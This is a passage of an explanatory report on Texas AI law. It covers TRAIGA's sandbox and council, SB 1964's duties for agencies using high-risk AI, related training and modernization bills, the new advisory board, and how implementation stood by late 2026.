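The act's bans took effect in January 2026, but the attorney general had until September 1 to put the complaint page online. The office could not use the act's own investigative power before the page existed, because that power depends on a complaint made through the page.

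### The sandbox and the new council

TRAIGA also created a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets a company test an AI system without a license or other authorization that state law would normally require. DIR, the state's technology agency, runs it. An applicant must describe the system, assess its possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would limit any harm. DIR and the agency that would normally regulate the business must both approve the application.

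A test can last up to 36 months, and DIR can extend it for good cause. During the test, the state cannot punish a company for breaking a waived rule. The state cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans, so a company still cannot build a system meant to discriminate unlawfully. Companies must report to DIR every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback, and DIR must report to the legislature every year.

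The main benefit for a company is time to find out whether a product works before paying for full compliance. The public takes on some of the risk because people may use a system that has not met the usual state requirements. The quarterly reports should help DIR notice problems, but the companies write them. The new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk, but DIR makes the decision.

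The council has seven members, who serve staggered four-year terms. The governor appoints three members and chooses the chair, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two members each. All must be members of the public who live in Texas and have expertise in at least one relevant area, such as AI, privacy, ethics or public policy. By contrast, two legislators led the 2023 advisory council.

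The council advises the legislature and state agencies, studies existing regulations, and looks for laws that hold back innovation. It must also examine whether technology companies have undue influence over regulation or use AI to censor competitors or users. But it cannot issue binding rules or override an agency. The three officials who appoint its members can shift its priorities as seats open, without any change in the law.

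### The cost and the burden on small developers

The Legislative Budget Board, which estimates the cost of bills, expected HB 149 to cost the state about $25 million through August 2027 and more than $10 million a year after that. The estimate included 12 new employees for the attorney general and eight for DIR. It also included $4.1 million to set up the attorney general's complaint and case systems and $3 million a year for DIR's technology. The board did not subtract income from penalties because it could not predict the amount.

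Texas Policy Research urged lawmakers to vote against the bill unless they amended it. It objected to the cost and warned that the council, though only advisory, could gradually gain a larger role. It argued that large companies could handle the legal work more easily than startups or volunteers who publish open-source software. It proposed lighter rules for small firms, protection for noncommercial open-source projects, and a full review of the council by 2030. Other critics told NY1 that the bill could weaken the United States in its competition with China.

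The final law requires less of small developers than these objections suggest. A startup does not have to register its system, file reports or pay for an audit unless it joins the sandbox. Its main risk is an investigation after a complaint, and it could then fix any violation before facing a penalty. Even so, answering a formal demand may require a lawyer, and the law has no exemption for small companies. The law's limited requirements do not justify its cost to the state as easily. If companies can cure most violations and the council can only advise, taxpayers may reasonably question whether the law is worth $25 million.

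### The federal challenge

When Abbott signed TRAIGA in June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state enforcement of AI rules. In a statement filed with the signed bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Abbott wrote that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would ultimately say. If federal law prohibited state enforcement, he wrote, he would instruct executive agencies to "take action necessary to ensure federal funding will not be compromised."

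The U.S. Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

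An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and TRAIGA took effect three weeks after the order. The order also called for a federal law to override state AI rules, except those on how state governments buy and use AI. TRAIGA's disclosure duty and its limits on government would therefore probably be safer from such a law than its bans on private conduct.

Abbott's instruction would not necessarily stop enforcement even if Congress passed such a law. Texans elect their attorney general separately, and the governor cannot simply order that office to drop a case.

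## The rules for state agencies since 2025

Senate Bill 1964, in force since September 1, 2025, is the most detailed Texas law on how state agencies and local governments use AI. It requires them to follow a code of ethics, tell the public about certain AI systems, and take extra care with software that affects who gets a government service. Sen. Tan Parker, who had co-chaired the 2023 AI Advisory Council, wrote the bill, and Rep. Giovanni Capriglione sponsored it in the House.

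Button voted for the bill on May 27, 2025, when the House approved it 119 to 23, and again the next day, when it passed 104 to 6 with 39 members absent, according to the roll calls on FastDemocracy (2025). The Senate accepted the House's changes 30 to 1, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 20. Texas Policy Research's *SB 1964* recommended a no vote and put the projected cost at about $7.28 million for 2026 and 2027.

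### Which governments and systems the law covers

The Texas Legislature's enrolled *S.B. No. 1964* places the heaviest duties on state agencies. Cities, counties and other local governments, which the 2024 inventory left out, must also adopt the code of ethics, post public notices and review their own high-risk systems, but they send that review to DIR only if it asks. EdTX's *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026) treats school districts as covered and tells them to appoint an AI risk officer and set up a board-approved process for vetting systems before acquiring them.

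The law's definition of an AI system is about as broad as TRAIGA's, but most of its precautions apply only to a "heightened scrutiny" system. An agency has to work through three points to decide whether it has one:

1. The software must bear on a "consequential decision," which is one with a significant effect on a person's access to a government service.
2. The agency must specifically intend the software to make that decision by itself or to be a "controlling factor" in it. A factor is controlling if it could change the outcome, or if staff rely on it without giving the matter meaningful thought.
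3. The software must not fall under an exception. The exceptions cover narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a person has already finished, preparing for an assessment, and detecting patterns in past decisions.

Suppose a housing agency buys software that scores applications for rent subsidies, and staff approve the applications with the highest scores. The software is a heightened scrutiny system because a different score could change who gets a subsidy. Software that only checks whether each form is complete probably falls under the exception for procedural tasks.

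A tool that summarizes each application for a caseworker is harder to classify. A summary that leaves out a disability could cost someone a subsidy, but the agency could argue that summarizing is only preparation. Because the definition and its exceptions depend on what a system is intended to do, an agency has some room to choose the less demanding category, and SB 1964 does not require anyone outside the agency to approve the choice.

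The focus on government services may also leave out some serious decisions. One use that worried the researcher Samantha Shorey was making predictions that affect how long someone stays on parole, and it isn't clear that such a prediction concerns access to a service.

Parker defended the narrow scope when he presented the bill to a Senate committee in April 2025. StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* reported that he said concentrating on higher-risk AI would "preserve innovation for everyday low-risk systems." That aim is reasonable, since a full risk review of every translation tool would take staff time and protect few people. But it makes the boundary between higher-risk and low-risk systems very important.

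### What an agency must do before and after it uses a system

The table lists the duties that apply to a system such as the rent subsidy software, from purchase to use, and compares each with the single inventory that agencies filed in 2024.

| Step | Duty under SB 1964 | The 2024 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Before use: ethics | Adopt DIR's code of ethics | No code existed |
| Before use: assessment (heightened scrutiny only) | Assess and document known security risks, performance and transparency measures | Agencies reported on security and outside testing, but did not have to test |
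| Before use: vendors (heightened scrutiny only) | Follow DIR's guidelines on making vendors manage risk by contract | Agencies named the vendor |
| Start of use: notice | Post a standard notice on related websites, applications and public computers | Agencies owed the public no notice |
| During use: impact assessment (heightened scrutiny only) | Describe risks of unlawful harm, system limitations and how the agency governs information | Agencies described the impact of decisions a system made independently |
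| After a material change (heightened scrutiny only) | Repeat the pre-use assessment | No update |
| During use: inventory | List AI systems in the agency's technology reports to DIR | One report, due July 1, 2024 |
| After a violation | Report it to the attorney general and, where applicable, DIR | No equivalent |

The main change is that an agency now has to examine a risky system before using it, not just report whether anyone has tested it. The housing agency would have to document how well its software performs before scoring the first application, and again if it changed the software, fed it different data or used it for another program. The agency still does this work itself, since SB 1964 does not require an independent test.

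Impact assessments deal more directly with discrimination. They cover "unlawful harm", which occurs when the use of AI leads to a consequential decision that illegally harms a member of a protected class. Unlike TRAIGA's ban on discrimination, the definition does not mention intent, so an assessment can cover unintended bias, but only if the harm violates some other law. The text sets no deadline for the assessment, so an agency could arguably start using a system before assessing it.

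SB 1964 makes these assessments confidential and lets an agency withhold them from the public without first asking the attorney general for a ruling. DIR can get a copy on request. Confidentiality may encourage agencies to write frankly about weaknesses, and publishing some details could help an attacker. But a tenant whom the housing agency turned down could not use the assessment to find out whether the agency knew its software made mistakes with applications like theirs.

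The standard notice must appear when a system deals with the public or is a controlling factor in a consequential decision. It must describe the system, its data sources, and the steps taken to comply with privacy laws and ethics standards. The requirement therefore extends to decision-making software that never deals with the public, which TRAIGA's disclosure rule does not cover. Public hospitals and academic medical centers can instead put a general sentence about AI in their patient consent forms.

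SB 1964 has a separate disclosure rule for state agencies, which does not apply when a reasonable person would know they are dealing with AI. TRAIGA has no such exception, so an agency covered by both laws would have to follow TRAIGA's stricter rule.

The new inventory is broader than the old one in some respects, since a system no longer has to contribute to a decision to be listed. For each system, the agency must evaluate its purpose and the measures taken to reduce risk, and explain how it supports the agency's strategic plan. The text does not require some of the information that agencies reported in 2024, such as each system's costs or known biases. DIR can request more information, so it could restore those items without a new law.

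### How the state enforces the duties

The attorney general reviews reported violations and can ask a court to order them stopped. SB 1964 sets no fines for agencies. Vendors can lose their contracts, which is a slower but more concrete penalty.

After the attorney general sends a vendor a notice of violation, the vendor has 30 days to respond or fix the problem. If it does neither, the agency warns that it intends to void the contract, and the vendor gets another 30 days. The agency can then void the contract without owing anything more. If agencies void more than one of a vendor's contracts this way, DIR refers the vendor to the state comptroller, who may bar it from state work.

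Residents can complain through a page on the attorney general's website and ask DIR for an explanation. SB 1964 does not specify what DIR must explain, and it does not give residents a right to have a person reconsider the decision. The code of ethics must address "public and internal redress," so the details depend on DIR's rules and on each agency. The attorney general must summarize the complaints and their outcomes for the legislature by November 30 of each even-numbered year, starting in 2026.

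The law also created a sandbox for government work, separate from TRAIGA's sandbox for companies. Vendors and public bodies can use it to test a system before deployment without complying fully with the usual regulations. They must send DIR quarterly reports on how the system performs and what they are doing about its risks.

### Training for employees and an AI division at DIR

Two House bills by Capriglione became law alongside SB 1964. House Bill 3512 requires AI training, and House Bill 2818 sets up an AI division within DIR. Abbott signed both on June 20, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *TX HB3512* (2025) and *TX HB2818* (2025), and both took effect that September.

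The enrolled bills give House vote totals without names, and the headings of the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 3512* (2025) and *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 2818* (2025) list only "Capriglione, et al." These documents therefore do not show how Button voted or whether she was a coauthor.

*H.B. No. 3512* responded to a concern that employees who did not understand AI would use it incorrectly, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. The bill requires yearly training for state employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties, and for every elected or appointed agency officer. A similar rule applies to local governments. In school districts, only the cybersecurity coordinator must take the course every year, and the district decides how often other employees take it.

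The House passed HB 3512 by 147 votes to 1 and later accepted the Senate's changes 119 to 18. A local government that receives a grant under the state's criminal justice grant program without having met the training requirement must repay the full amount and cannot get another grant for two years. Local governments must also arrange periodic audits of their compliance with the training rules. SB 1964 does not require audits of the AI systems themselves.

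HB 2818 promotes the use of AI by state agencies. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, agencies rely on old computer systems, and replacing them can cost more than an agency has budgeted, partly because the projects need so many people. DIR's new division helps agencies use generative AI, which produces text or computer code, to modernize or replace those systems. The House passed the bill 111 to 14 and accepted the Senate's version 105 to 32.

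The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2818* requires that any vendor the division hires use its generative AI to do most of the work, but does not explain how to measure that. The division must also report how much time and money each completed project saved compared with traditional methods. It does not have to report errors in the new software or the cost of fixing them later, so these reports could make a project look cheaper than it was.

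### The Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board

SB 1964 also created the Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board to help agencies adopt AI. The governor or the governor's designee chooses six members from state agencies and two members of the public with expertise in technology. Members serve two-year terms without pay.

Abbott filled all eight seats on November 6, 2025, as the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) announced. Four of the members are chief information officers:

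- Heather Hall, Texas Workforce Commission
- Sylvia Hernandez Kauffman, Health and Human Services Commission
- Tina McLeod, Office of the Attorney General
- Anh Selissen, Department of Transportation

The other two officials are Ronald Steffa, chief financial officer of the prison agency, and David Bolduc, who heads the Office of Public Insurance Counsel. The public members are Jaclyn Beerens, a vice president at the technology consulting firm CGI, and Josh Chacona, a regional vice president at the data company Snowflake.

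The board's members know how agencies buy and run software, which suits its task. The board shares information among agencies, advises DIR, looks for ways to use AI to reduce paperwork, and recommends eliminating rules that hold back innovation. SB 1964 gives it no power to investigate an agency or stop a project, although StateScoop called it an oversight board.

The board has a narrower range of expertise than the 2023 council, which reserved seats for specialists in ethics, law enforcement and constitutional rights. Both public members work for technology companies, and one of the board's duties is to find ways to streamline how the state buys AI. Their experience may help with that task, but firms like theirs could benefit from easier sales to the state.

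### What DIR and the agencies had done by late 2026

DIR's board adopted the code of ethics and minimum standards in February 2026, five months after SB 1964 took effect. Both are in Chapter 219 of the Texas Administrative Code, the state's collection of agency rules. SB 1964 required them to follow a risk management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

*TAC219 General Information*, a page from the University of Texas at El Paso, explains that under the code, people must be able to review a system's inputs and outputs and to disable it if it produces harmful or inaccurate results. For the rent subsidy software, that would mean keeping a way to process applications without the scores.

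By May, DIR had published a template for the public notice, called AI System Facts, and was offering its own policy on acceptable uses of AI as a model for other agencies, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. Agencies do not have to send their completed notices to DIR, so anyone comparing them would have to collect them from individual websites and applications.

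Training was further along. By early May, DIR had received 87 applications from training programs, certified 57 and turned down 21. HB 3512 required it to certify only five. DIR also released its own free course on April 7.

DIR expected state agencies to adopt AI ethics policies by August. The Texas Workforce Commission adopted one in July, according to Citizen Portal's *TWC adopts AI ethics policy limiting public AI use* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the commission's meeting. The summary describes a policy that requires staff to use approved tools, keep people in charge of AI, and avoid putting personal or nonpublic information into public AI services.

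For the inventory, DIR added questions to its 2026 Information Resources Deployment Review, a survey of agencies' technology. For each business application an agency reported, DIR asked whether it used AI, whether that AI fell under heightened scrutiny, and how the agency was reducing the risks. Agencies completed the review between January and March, and Industry Insider reported that all of them took part. DIR planned to publish a final report in the fall.

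Every agency responded, but that does not show that the answers were complete or that the systems worked well. The timing also limits what this first round can show about compliance, because agencies answered while DIR was still adopting the rules and months before their own ethics policies were due.
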